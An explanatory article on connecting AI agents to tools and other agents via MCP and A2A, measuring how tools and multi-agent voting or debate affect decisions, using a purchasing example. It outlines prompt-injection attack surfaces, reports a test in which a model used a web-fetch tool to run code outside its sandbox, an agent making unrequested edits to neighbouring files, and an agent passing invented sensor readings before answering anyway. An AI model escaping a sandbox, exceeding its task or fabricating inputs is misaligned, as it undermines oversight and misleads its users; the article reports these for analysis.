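# Connecting AI agents to tools and to other agents: what it adds to their decisions and what it exposes

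## How an agent is connected to tools and to other agents

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop in which it reads some text, chooses an action, sees the result and continues. A language model by itself can only produce text, so it cannot look up this morning's price of steel or pay an invoice. Agents get such abilities by calling tools, which are programs like a search engine, a database query, an email sender or a code runner. An agent can also pass work to other agents, including those that belong to other companies. A connection is any channel through which an agent receives content from, or acts on, a tool or another agent.

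Developers used to write a separate connector for each pairing of application and tool. Connecting ten applications to twenty tools could take two hundred connectors, while a shared standard takes thirty pieces of software, one for each application and tool. Two open standards now fill that role. Anthropic, maker of the Claude models, introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect AI applications to tools and data. Google followed in April 2025 with Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets agents find each other and exchange tasks. Model Context Protocol (2026), the maintainers' release post of July 2026, reports nearly half a billion downloads a month of MCP's main software kits. Downloads overcount users because automated builds fetch the same kit repeatedly, but MCP is clearly in wide use.

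Suppose a manufacturer hands its routine purchasing to an agent. The agent can open suppliers' web pages, search the company's contracts, read and send email, and start payments. A maintenance manager writes to say the plant needs 200 ball bearings by the 20th.

### The loop

The context is all the text the model reads before its next step. The software that assembles this text is usually called the harness. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic model as a language model plus a harness, the code that builds prompts, calls tools, keeps track of state and runs the loop without a person prompting each step.

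For the bearings, the harness starts with the company's standing instructions, the manager's request and a description of each available tool. The model reads all of this and writes a continuation. If it needs a fact it lacks, the continuation takes a fixed form that names a tool and supplies its arguments. The model's part ends there, because it runs nothing itself. The harness recognises the form and passes the call to an ordinary program, which does the work and returns a result. In MCP's format, with the identifying fields left out, a call to look up a contract price might be:

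```json
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "contract_price",
            "arguments": {"supplier": "Harrow", "item": "6204", "quantity": 200}}}
```

and the result:

```json
{"result": {"isError": false,
            "content": [{"type": "text",
                         "text": "EUR 3.10 each. Delivery in 5 working days."}]}}
```

The harness adds the result to the context, and the model reads the longer text. The model can then call another tool or write a final answer, which ends the loop.

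Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, put the same loop in symbols. Let hₜ be the history at step t: the task, and every observation, action and piece of tool feedback so far. Let mₜ be whatever memory the agent keeps besides, such as a summary of earlier work. The model picks its action aₜ from a probability distribution that depends on hₜ and mₜ. The action is either a tool together with its arguments, or "finish" together with an answer. A tool call returns feedback fₜ and may also change the state of the world. Then the history grows:

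hₜ₊₁ = hₜ ⊕ (aₜ, fₜ, oₜ₊₁)

where ⊕ means "append" and oₜ₊₁ is what the agent observes next. Looking up a price leaves the world as it was, while a payment does not, and the notation covers both with the same kind of call. The feedback also stays. If the contract tool returns a wrong price at the third step, that price is still in the history when the agent pays at the twelfth, unless the harness has trimmed or summarised it in the meantime.

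### The Model Context Protocol

MCP splits the work among a host, clients and servers. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes the host as the application that holds the conversation and coordinates the model. A server is a program that provides access to a tool or a store of data, and it can run on the same machine or on the internet. The host creates a separate client for each server, and that client connects only to that server. The procurement application would therefore run four clients, one each for web pages, contracts, email and payments.

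A client sends a server a request to list its tools. For each tool, the server returns a name, a plain-language description and a schema, which formally defines the arguments the tool accepts. The host puts these into the context, and the model uses them to choose which tool to call and when. The specification page, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), calls this "model-controlled".

Whoever builds a server writes its tool descriptions. If the company's bank supplies the payments server, the bank, rather than the company or the model's maker, wrote the sentences that the model reads when it considers making a payment. A server's list of tools can change, and the server can notify clients when it does. Tool names need only be unique within one server, so two servers may both offer a tool named "search", and the host has to tell them apart. Servers can also attach annotations about how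 a tool behaves, which clients must treat as untrusted unless they trust the server.

Failures also come back as text. If the agent asks for delivery on a date that has already passed, the server can return a result with an error flag and a plain explanation, which the model can read before trying again with a later date. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a tool call and that applications show a call's inputs before sending them. It prescribes no particular interface, so the people who built and configured the host decide whether anyone at the factory sees a payment before it is sent.

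The revision of 28 July 2026 removed the opening handshake, in which a client and a server exchanged versions and capabilities, and the session identifier that tied later requests to it. A busy service runs many copies of the same server, and sessions meant that either a client's requests had to return to the copy that held its session or all the copies had to share a store of sessions. Every request now carries its own protocol version, client identity and list of capabilities, so any copy can answer it. A client can ask for a server's capabilities beforehand but does not have to.

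The new rules also change how a server requests input during a call. A payments server that needed confirmation used to send its own request to the client over a connection that both sides held open. Now it responds to the payment call with a result meaning "input required" and lists what it needs. The client gets the answer from the user and resends the original call with the answer attached.

A server that must keep information between calls, such as a half-filled order, now returns an identifier, and the model copies it into later calls. The maintainers found this better than hidden session state because the identifier is visible to the model, which can carry it from tool to tool. However, bookkeeping that ordinary software used to handle out of sight now passes through the model's context. Under the specification's guidance, servers with authenticated users should check the caller's permission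 on every call instead of treating the identifier as proof of permission. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* describes the overhaul as shifting security duties from the protocol to developers and operators.

### Agent2Agent

A tool does one defined thing when an agent calls it, but another agent may take an hour, reply with a question, or refuse the job. The A2A standard is designed for this kind of exchange between agents. *A2A v1.0*, a developer guide by Ghumare (2026), reduces the standard to four objects: the agent card, the task, the message and the artifact.

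An agent card is a file in which an agent's operator states what the agent is, what it can do, where to reach it and how clients prove their identity to it. The operator usually puts the file at a fixed path on its own web domain, though a client can also get it from a registry or from the client's configuration. Harrow, the bearing supplier, might publish a card for a sales agent whose listed skill is quoting prices and delivery dates. The procurement agent's software fetches the card, picks the first interface listed there that it can use, and sends a message. A message consists of parts, which can be text, files, links or structured data.

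The sales agent may answer a simple question with just a message. Otherwise it opens a task, a unit of work with its own identifier and a state that the buyer can follow. A task is first submitted, then working. It can pause for more input or for authorisation, and it ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. The task's output, here a quotation, is called an artifact. By default the buyer's call waits until the task ends or pauses. For longer jobs the buyer can check back at intervals, keep a stream of updates open, or register an address for notifications.

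The A2A specification is written for agents that share none of their memory, plans or tools, so the buyer cannot tell whether Harrow's quotation came from a price list or a guess. The agent's card does not show this either. Ghumare remarks that a card's examples of what the agent can do are closer to product copy than to documentation, which is fair, since other agents read them when deciding where to send work. Version 1.0 of A2A, from March 2026, added signed cards, which the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) presents as a way to verify identity. A signature shows who issued a card, but the claims in the card may still be false.

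The foundation, an industry body that now hosts both A2A and MCP, lists uses that already resemble the procurement case. Google Cloud and PayPal are extending A2A so that shopping and merchant agents can work together on pricing and fulfilment, with a separate protocol to authorise payment. Huawei uses A2A to connect the assistant in its phone operating system to agents inside apps.

For most purposes, who runs the agent on the other end matters more than the message format, and a protocol does not determine this. Large tasks are often divided by an orchestrator, an agent that assigns the parts to subagents and combines their results. When a single company runs all of these agents, it writes their instructions, picks their models, can read their logs and can switch any of them off. If a subagent misreads a delivery date, someone at the company can find the page it misread. With Harrow's sales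 agent, the buyer has only a card, a task identifier and a series of states. Harrow can replace the model behind the agent overnight without telling anyone. The agent also works for Harrow, so it has good reason to quote promptly but no reason to mention that a competitor is cheaper.

### One purchase from start to finish

The manager's email appears in the agent's context below the company's standing instructions, which require the agent to compare at least three suppliers and to get confirmation for any payment above €500. The agent calls the contracts tool and learns that Harrow must supply the bearings at €3.10 each. Acting as orchestrator, it then starts two subagents. Each reads the web pages of one other supplier in its own context and sends back a sentence or two. One supplier sells the bearings at €2.85 but would deliver in three weeks, which is too late. The other has none in stock.

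The procurement agent then sends Harrow's sales agent a request over A2A. The task pauses for input on whether the bearings should have rubber seals. The procurement agent searches the company's email, finds last year's order, and replies that they should. The sales agent completes the task by returning a quotation for €620, delivery on the 18th, and Harrow's bank details. The procurement agent calls the payments tool, and the payments server responds with a request for confirmation. After the manager approves, the client repeats the call and the server makes the payment.

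Decision quality means how often, and by how much, an agent's answers and actions are right for the task, measured against a stated baseline. Whether this purchase was a good decision depends largely on the baseline. The same model without tools could not have known the contract price, so the connections were worth a great deal by that comparison. A two-line script that reorders from the contract supplier would have bought the same bearings for the same money, so the agent added nothing compared with the script. The size of the errors matters as well as their frequency. Suppose two agents each make a hundred purchases of €620. One overpays by 2 per cent on ten of them and loses €124. The other makes only one mistake, a payment to the wrong account, but loses €620, five times as much.

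By the time the agent pays, its context holds the company's instructions, the manager's request, tool descriptions by several outside developers, a contract record, summaries of two strangers' web pages, an old email and a quotation from a supplier's machine. The model receives all of it, instructions and data alike, as one sequence of text. Harnesses mark standing instructions and tool results differently, and model makers train their models to give the marked passages different weight. But the markers are part of the same sequence, and the weighting is learned behavior that nothing in the software enforces. A conventional program can send a database its command and a customer's name separately, so that the database never runs the name as a command, but a language model has no separate input for data. Having the model ignore every instruction it finds in data would not help, because ordinary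 business data is full of instructions that a good buyer follows, such as "Quote the order number on your payment."

The single stream also affects coupling, the degree to which a fault or change in one connected part affects the others. MCP keeps servers apart by leaving the full conversation with the host, so the contracts server is not supposed to see the email or the payments. Yet a wrong unit price in a contract record can still change the amount that the payments server sends, because the model reads the price and writes the payment amount. The payments server can stop the error by checking each amount against a purchase order in its own records. If it instead accepts whatever figure the agent supplies, the contracts database and the bank account are tightly coupled, even though they are not directly connected.

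The attack surface is the set of points at which an attacker can put something into a system or take something out. An attacker can put text into the procurement agent through every supplier page it opens, every email it receives, tool descriptions, agent cards and quotations. An attacker can take out data or money through outgoing email and payments, and also data through the arguments of any call, which go to whoever runs the server. Even a tool that only fetches web pages sends data out, because the supplier's computer receives the address the agent requests, which can contain text.

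## What tools add to an agent's answers and decisions

The procurement agent paid the contract price for its bearings because it could look the price up. A researcher can measure how much such a lookup helps by running the same model on the same cases with and without the tool, then comparing the two decisions in each case. The tool will correct some decisions that the model gets wrong on its own. It will also cause errors in some cases the model would have got right, because the tool returns something misleading or the model misreads the result. The tool's net effect is the share of cases it corrects minus the share in which it causes an error.

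Let p be the share of cases that the model decides correctly without the tool. Let c be the share of its wrong decisions that the tool corrects, and s the share of its right decisions that the tool spoils. Then:

net effect = (1 − p)·c − p·s

In an invented example, the model alone handles 700 of 1,000 orders correctly. The tool corrects 80 per cent (c) of the 300 wrong ones, which is 240, and spoils 2 per cent (s) of the 700 right ones, which is 14, so accuracy rises from 70 to 92.6 per cent. If the model handled 980 orders correctly on its own, the same tool would correct 16 orders and spoil about 20, and the company would do better to disconnect it. The tool breaks even when p/(1 − p) equals c/s, where p is the model's unaided accuracy. In this example, that happens when p is about 97.6 per cent.

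Published comparisons usually give only the agent's accuracy with and without the tool. The difference is the net effect, but a gain of 4 points could mean that the tool corrected 4 per cent of the answers and spoiled none, or that it corrected 14 per cent and spoiled 10 per cent. Models also answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so some decisions would change even without a tool. Running the model twice without the tool shows how many.

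### What different tools can correct

Tools can give an agent current or private information that its model lacks. Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, has a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, so its training data contains no steel prices from September. The manufacturer's contracts are also missing from that data because they are private. Reasoning cannot supply these facts, but a database query can. On a test made up entirely of contract prices, the model would score close to zero without the database and close to 100 per cent with it.

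Most benchmarks mix such questions with others, and some leave them out on purpose. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions across dozens of subjects, designed to be hard for specialists and difficult to answer with a quick internet search. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the model answered 60.9 per cent correctly by reasoning alone and 65.0 per cent when it could also search the web, fetch pages and run code. Two earlier Anthropic models gained more from tools. So did the older Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web page summarising the test.

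| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points | Net share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 | 16% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% | 6.0 | 14% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 | 10% |

Fable 5.1 scores clearly higher than the other models without tools, but the scores barely differ with them. Perhaps it recalls or works out some of what the others had to look up. The comparison is rough because, with tools, Mythos Preview could use up to 3 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per question and Fable 5.1 only 1 million. The models also got search and the ability to run code together, so we can't tell from the scores how much each helped.

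Anthropic let the model fetch only addresses that had already appeared in the conversation, because its internal tests had shown that a model could use a tool for reading web pages to act on the internet. When the tool accepted any address, a model could send its own code through public web services, which ran the code outside the sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain the model).

**Exact computation.** A language model that multiplies two long numbers without a tool predicts the digits and sometimes gets one wrong. A calculator or a short program prevents that error but not errors in setting up the problem. If the procurement agent leaves out the delivery charge, the program will add the remaining figures correctly, but the total will still be too low.

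Strong models now make few errors for such tools to correct, at least on mathematics problems with a single final answer. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, on 49 problems drawn from research abstracts of June 2026, with four runs per problem. Accuracy was 91.33 per cent without tools (179 of 196 attempts) and 93.88 per cent with them (184 of 196). The five additional correct attempts could come from as few as two problems, so the tools may have given a small benefit or none. Some of the abstracts may also have been in the training data, which would raise the score without tools and leave fewer errors for tools to correct.

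**Checking a draft by running it.** An agent that writes a program can run it, read the error message and try again. This removes mistakes that show up when the program runs, such as a crash or a wrong output on a case the agent tried. It can't remove mistakes that no test checks for, and tests are often poor. ProgramBench is a benchmark of 200 tasks in which an agent has to rebuild an existing program to behave like the original. Anthropic dropped 34 of the tasks because the original program scored below 90 per cent on the tests. An agent that trusted such a test would keep trying to fix code that already worked.

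FrontierCode, a set of 150 programming tasks, shows a different gap in what an agent can learn by running its code. Its graders check whether the code works and whether the agent changed only the files it had to. At higher effort, more of Fable 5.1's solutions met the correctness criteria, but its overall score fell. The agent had started making small changes that nobody had requested, such as adding a comment in a neighbouring file. Running the code would not have revealed these changes, because they didn't break the program.

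**Feedback from acting.** Some facts are in no database, and an agent has to find them by trying something. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based environments in which the agent must explore and infer the goal. It can learn the rules only by seeing the results of its moves. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent, at a cost of about $19,000, and on 96 per cent of levels it used fewer actions than the median person tested. The model turned what it observed into compact logical rules and used them to plan. The harness for this run preserved the model's reasoning between requests so that it could reuse earlier work.

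Purchasing offers much weaker feedback. If the agent overpays by 2 per cent, the payments server still reports success. If it pays the wrong account, the feedback may be a supplier's complaint three weeks later. Exploration is also riskier when an action can't be undone, so an agent shouldn't learn which bank accounts are genuine by sending money to them.

### When tools make answers worse

In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when models get tools for questions they can already answer. They tested sixteen models on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. Each model answered every question eight times without tools and eight times with tools it was free to ignore. The researchers called a question simple for a model if at least half of that model's attempts without tools were correct, and complex otherwise.

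Tools lowered the average accuracy of six leading models of the time from 93.20 to 86.40 per cent on simple questions, but raised it from 16.42 to 45.97 per cent on complex ones. They hurt small models most. Llama 3.2 3B, an open model, dropped from 88.58 to 39.43 per cent accuracy on its simple questions and also did worse on the complex ones.

Part of both shifts probably comes from how the researchers sorted the questions. A model that is unsure of an answer may get five of eight attempts right by luck, so the question counts as simple. The model is then likely to do worse on the next eight attempts, with or without tools. Similarly, bad luck can make a question count as complex, and the model is then likely to do better the second time. The result for GLM-4.6, one of the six leading models, fits this explanation. It gained 28.4 points on complex questions while averaging 0.10 tool calls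 per question. At most one attempt in ten can have included a call, so the calls themselves can explain at most 10 of those points.

Zeng and colleagues also ran a version that largely avoids the problem. They had models answer each question 1,024 times without tools, enough for luck to nearly average out, and sorted the questions by those scores. The questions were a mix of GSM8K and competition problems. Tools still lowered accuracy on questions that the models usually got right alone. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, tools began to lower accuracy on questions it got right about 80 per cent of the time without them, and helped most on those it got right 20 to 40 per cent of the time. So the harm on easy questions looks real, though it is probably smaller than the first experiment suggests.

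The researchers suspect that needless calls clutter the context and disrupt reasoning that would have succeeded without them. A model that called tools only when it needed them would keep the answers that tools correct and avoid most of the errors they introduce. The models in the study were bad at judging when they needed a tool. The six leading models made almost as many calls per simple question (0.53) as per complex one (0.58). Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on questions it answered correctly more than 90 per cent of the time, and often made none on questions it nearly always got wrong.

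Training may be one cause. Developers often reward a model only for a correct final answer, so a pointless call doesn't reduce its reward. Zeng and colleagues found that tool use rose during such training. When they changed the reward to count efficiency as well, calls fell by 66.7 per cent in a model with 7 billion parameters and by 60.7 per cent in one with 32 billion, with no loss of accuracy. But they tested this on mathematics problems, where a trainer can check each answer. In purchasing, penalising calls might teach the agent to guess prices instead of looking them up.

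Models also call tools that have nothing to do with the question. In a standard test that offers only irrelevant tools, leading models still called one about 20 per cent of the time, and open models did so 37.5 per cent of the time. A longer list of tools makes the choice harder. When an agent has thousands of tools, their descriptions no longer fit comfortably in the context, so developers add a search step that picks out a few likely ones. Xu and colleagues describe several variants. One has the model describe the tool it needs, then searches for the closest real one. Another lets the model request tool descriptions as it works. Any of these searches can miss the right tool, leaving the model to choose among wrong ones.

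An agent can also choose the right tool but fill in the wrong values, which Xu and colleagues list among the common sources of error. A purchasing agent might put the requested delivery date in the field for the order date. The server can reject a date that has already passed, but it would accept a plausible date that is wrong.

Agents with web access can also repeat errors from the pages they read. When Anthropic ran Humanity's Last Exam with web access, it blocked sites known to discuss the exam. It also had another model check the transcripts for answers that seemed to come from such sources, and it marked the confirmed cases as incorrect. These precautions make sense only if a model will take an answer from a page without working it out. Doing so raises the exam score when the page is right, but it leads to a bad decision when, for example, a supplier's page still shows last year's price.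 The agent's answer then looks better supported than a guess because it comes with a source. This can happen without an attacker, though attackers do write pages for agents to read.

### Wrong answers from correct tools

A company can remove the bad pages, test every tool and still get wrong decisions from its agent. *Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents* (Ajenifujah, Dong and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Michigan and General Motors, describes an experiment in which the tools could not be at fault. It used data from ultrasonic metal welding, which joins battery parts by vibrating them together. Sensors record each weld, or cycle. From the recordings, two existing classifiers estimate whether the welder's tooling is new, worn or damaged, and whether the metal surface is clean, polished or contaminated.

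The agents could access the classifiers only through software tools. A technician might ask which of eight cycles shows the most wear, or which is the first whose tooling is no longer new. For each question, a short script produced the reference answer by applying the stated rule to the same classifiers' outputs. If an agent gave a different answer, it had gathered or combined the outputs incorrectly.

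All six models answered every question about a single cycle correctly, but not all of them did so on six questions about several cycles, which were asked three times each. The researchers also asked three of those six questions in 27 different wordings, again three times each.

| Model | Correct, original wording (of 18) | Correct, varied wording (of 81) | Cost per task, varied wording |
|---|---|---|---|
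| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 80 | $0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 | 80 | $0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18 | 72 | $0.32 |
| o4-mini | 17 | 69 | $0.05 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12 | 58 | $0.02 |
| GPT-4.1 | 7 | 44 | $0.05 |

Most of the failures came from how the tools kept track of cycles. One tool loads a cycle into working memory. The tools that read values take no cycle number and use whichever cycle the agent loaded last, so an agent has to read each cycle before loading the next.

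GPT-4.1 often requested all eight loads in a row. The tools all worked exactly as described, but each load replaced the one before, so only the eighth cycle remained when the agent began to read. When asked for the first cycle that was not new, it classified only the eighth cycle and then answered 12798, the first cycle on the list. The correct answer was 12891. It made the same mistake in all three repeats and left most of its permitted calls unused.

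Ajenifujah and colleagues then repeated four of the questions with fuller logs, for 72 attempts in all, and traced each of the 15 failures to its cause. In ten, the agent never obtained the value it needed to answer the question. In four, it obtained the value but still named the first cycle on the list. In the last, o4-mini passed invented sensor readings to a tool that takes no arguments. The software rejected seven of its eight calls with a plain error message. The agent had a real reading for only one cycle but still picked a cycle as its answer.

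The scores may overstate how well the weaker agents did. All six models got full marks when asked how many of the eight cycles had a confidence below 99 per cent. The correct answer was zero, and an agent that had looked at only one cycle would also have answered zero. A correct answer is therefore poor evidence that the agent checked all eight cycles, and the researchers did not include this question in their audit.

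By default, a model could request several tool calls in a single turn. In October 2026 the team turned that option off, so GPT-4.1 had to see the result of each call before making the next. It answered correctly in all 60 attempts, compared with 25 of 60 under the default. The model, questions and tools were the same.

A more thorough fix would be to have the agent name the cycle in every call, so that it has no hidden state to lose track of. The team is now testing this. The maintainers of MCP did something similar in their July revision, replacing hidden sessions with identifiers that the model copies from call to call. The welding results give some support for that choice, though a model can also copy an identifier wrongly.

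The stronger models also made mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 got the question about the most worn cycle wrong in nine of 27 attempts. Several cycles had a probability of wear so close to 1 that they were practically tied, and the instructions said to break ties by choosing the cycle listed first. Opus passed over the correct cycle because of a difference in probability of about 2.6 billionths. A plant manager would hardly mind which of two equally worn cycles the agent named, but an agent that reads a rule about wear this literally could do the same with a price limit or a delivery date.

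The study covers one welding process, one set of tools, and models from two companies. None of the models was among the strongest by late 2026, and the study doesn't measure how often newer models make such errors. The errors can arise the same way in other agents, because any agent that answers questions about a batch has to fetch every item, keep each value with its item and apply the rule to all of them. The mistakes are also hard to notice, since a technician who reads "cycle 12798" has no reason to doubt it without the log of calls.

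An agent could get a perfect score in this experiment and still give wrong answers about the metal, because the scoring counted faithful relaying of a classifier's output as correct. On conditions left out of training, the tooling classifier was right 92.2 per cent of the time and the surface classifier only 56.8 per cent, so an agent relaying the surface classifier's output would have passed on many wrong labels.

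As with the bearings, a short script is a harder baseline to beat than a model without tools. Here the script gave the reference answer every time at negligible cost. The agent's advantage over the script is that technicians can ask it new questions in ordinary words, so a plant where they ask the same six questions every day should use the script.

### Counting what a mistake costs

Tool calls cost money, and the cost grows faster than the number of calls because the model rereads the whole context at every turn. A needless call early in a task therefore costs more than the same call at the end. If the context starts at 2,000 tokens and each turn adds 500, ten turns require 42,500 input tokens in total and twenty turns require 135,000, more than three times as many. In the welding study, Claude Haiku 4.5 read an average of 75,608 tokens per task and wrote 1,583.

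Xu and colleagues describe the aim of a tool-using agent as maximizing the expected value of R − λ·C, where R is the reward for doing the task well, C is the cost of the run in money, time or risk, and λ is the weight the owner gives to cost. The formula at the start of this section leaves out cost and treats all errors as equal, and for purchases the second simplification can reverse the conclusion.

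In the invented example of 1,000 orders, the price lookup corrected 240 and spoiled 14. If each corrected order had been a 2 per cent overpayment on €620, the lookup saved €12.40 each time, or €2,976 in total. If each spoiled order came from an outdated record with a supplier's old bank details, and the company lost the full €620 each time, those 14 orders cost €8,680. The lookup would then have raised accuracy by 22.6 points but lost the company €5,704. To save money overall, the company would have to keep the spoiled orders to four or fewer. It could do this by having the payments server reject any account that does not match its own list of suppliers, without improving the model or the lookup.

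## When several agents decide better than one

A rule in the payments server can stop a payment to the wrong account, but it can't detect that the agent overlooked a cheaper supplier or misread a contract. A company might hope to catch such mistakes by using more agents. Several agents can search in parallel, each covering different suppliers, or answer the same question separately and vote. One agent can criticise another's draft. Agents can also specialise, with one given tools for reading contracts and another given tools for checking technical drawings.

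Running several agents takes more computation than running one, and a single agent also tends to do better with more computation. A fair test therefore gives the team and the single agent the same amount. Much of the gain that developers report for teams disappears in that comparison, but some remains.

### Votes and shared errors

Voting is the easiest of these methods to analyse. Suppose that n agents, an odd number, each answer a yes-or-no question correctly with probability p, and that their errors are independent. The majority is right when more than half of the agents are right, which has probability

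P = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k agents are right. With five agents that are each right 70 per cent of the time, exactly three are right in 30.9 per cent of cases, four in 36.0 per cent and all five in 16.8 per cent. The vote is therefore right in 83.7 per cent of cases, almost 14 points better than any one agent. But voting magnifies whatever tendency the agents have. If each is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right just 31.7 per cent of the time.

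Independence is a lot to ask of agents that run the same model and read the same documents. If the contract record has the wrong price, five agents that look it up will all report the wrong price. Researchers usually measure shared error by the pairwise correlation ρ, which is 0 when one agent's success tells you nothing about another's, and 1 when two agents are always right or wrong together. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of N agents that are right:

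variance = (1 + (N − 1)ρ) · p(1 − p)/N

When the correlation between agents' errors (ρ) is 0.3, five agents average out their errors only as well as 2.3 independent agents would, and a thousand only as well as 3.3.

The correlation still doesn't determine how accurate the vote will be. Five agents that are each right 70 per cent of the time, with a ρ of 0.3, might behave as one agent on 30 per cent of questions and independently on the rest. The vote is then right 79.6 per cent of the time, which keeps most of the gain they would get if they were fully independent. But the same figures could also arise if half the questions are easy and each agent gets them right 95 per cent of the time, while the other half are hard and each agent gets them right 45 per cent of the time. The vote is then right 70.3 per cent of the time, hardly better than one agent. In this second case, adding agents would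 lower the accuracy towards 50 per cent, because a very large group would get nearly every easy question right and nearly every hard one wrong.

Language models share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. On one set of four-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A second opinion from another vendor may therefore add less as models improve.

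*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. Some of the shortfall probably also comes from giving weak models the same vote as strong ones.

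The same problem affects models from 2026. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. If every model gets a question wrong, the right answer can't be recovered by voting or by a router, a program that picks one model for each question. Accuracy therefore can't exceed 1 − β, where β is the share of questions that all the models miss. On 330 competition mathematics problems, all 67 models missed the same 17, or 5.2 per cent. The rate predicted from pairwise correlations was a little over 2 per cent. Seventeen problems are few to draw conclusions from, but the gap also appeared in programming tasks.

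Below that ceiling, there is often room for improvement that nobody knows how to use. On a mix of easier tests, Chen's best model scored 92.3 per cent, while at least one of 15 models was right on 96.7 per cent of questions. A router trained to choose a model for each question scored 90.6 per cent on questions held back from its training, against 90.1 for the best model alone. When Chen had GPT-5 mini do the choosing, it always picked the same model, the one with the best overall score.

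Choosing models that fail on different questions helps somewhat. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups selected for diversity with equally capable groups. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks and more right ones on nine. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, wrong answers fell by 0.86 per 100 questions. On the exception, Humanity's Last Exam, the diverse groups gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 but also 1.2 fewer right ones, because they more often failed to reach a majority. That could still suit a purchasing department, which can send an order to a person when the vote is split.

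### What debate adds to a vote

In a typical debate, each agent first answers alone. It then reads the other agents' answers and reasoning and can revise its own, usually for two or three rounds. The group votes at the end. Researchers disagree about what the discussion adds beyond the vote.

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) compares two mathematical accounts of debate between agents, both from 2025. Choi and colleagues assume that an agent shifts its belief towards an answer according to how many peers gave it, whether the answer is right or wrong. Under this assumption, a round of debate can change individual agents' beliefs, but the expected belief in the correct answer stays the same, which makes the process a martingale. Hu and colleagues treat each peer's answer as evidence about an underlying idea that the question depends on, and they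 prove that debate can beat a vote under certain conditions. A lot depends on whether a right answer is more persuasive than a wrong one, for instance because its reasoning survives checking.

Most of the experiments favour voting. *Debate or Vote* (2025) attributes most of the gain from debate to the vote it includes. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, averaged 72.1 per cent across several benchmarks as a single agent and 76.9 per cent when several agents took a majority vote without discussion.

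*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) made a more careful comparison with 23 small open models. In each debate, three agents talked for three rounds and produced nine answers. The study compared this with a vote among nine separate answers from the same model. Averaged over two mathematics tests and two knowledge tests, one agent scored 80.4 per cent, the debate 84.4 and the vote 84.8. The debate took 1.6 times as long as the vote and used 3.4 times as many tokens, because the agents had to reread each other's answers.

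Debate looks slightly better in the transcripts than in the scores. Agents changed wrong answers to right ones more often than the reverse, so right answers were more persuasive, contrary to the strictest version of the martingale account. Nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange. But nine separate answers corrected the same errors at least as well as debate did. Ferreira and colleagues also found that long debates overflowed some models' context. Before they fixed this, debate looked 1.8 points worse than voting, so similar overflows may have made debate look worse in earlier studies too.

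They chose small models because strong ones already get nearly everything right on these tests, so the results don't show how debate would do with strong models on harder questions. Debate did win in one older test, in which *MADIAVE* (2025) had GPT-4o infer product attributes that a listing implies but doesn't state. With ten model calls for each method, a debate between two agents scored 87.9 per cent and a majority vote 86.7. The advantage depended on the arrangement, as debate with more agents and only two rounds scored between 85.2 and 86.8 per cent.

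A company could also have other agents judge a finished answer. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges of whether answers were correct. The best jury of three was right 89.61 per cent of the time, and the best single judge was right 89.55 per cent of the time at a third of the cost. Discussion sometimes led a judge that had been right to adopt a confident judge's wrong verdict.

Giving copies of one model different characters doesn't help much either. Ferreira and colleagues found that personas usually lowered accuracy, by 2.1 to 4.4 points in the clearest cases. The personas were extreme, including a Zen master who communicates in koans, so the result is weak evidence about sensible job descriptions. But a job description by itself gives an agent no new facts. Five agents can vote on whether a bearing will fit, but they can't check unless at least one of them can open the engineering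 drawings.

### Dividing the work

Agents learn different things when each does a different part of a task. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, makes the best-known case for this approach. An orchestrator plans the research and usually starts three to five subagents, which search in parallel. On Anthropic's internal research test, a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents led by Claude Opus 4 outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2 per cent. When asked to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the team split up the list and found them, while the single agent failed after a slow, step-by-step search.

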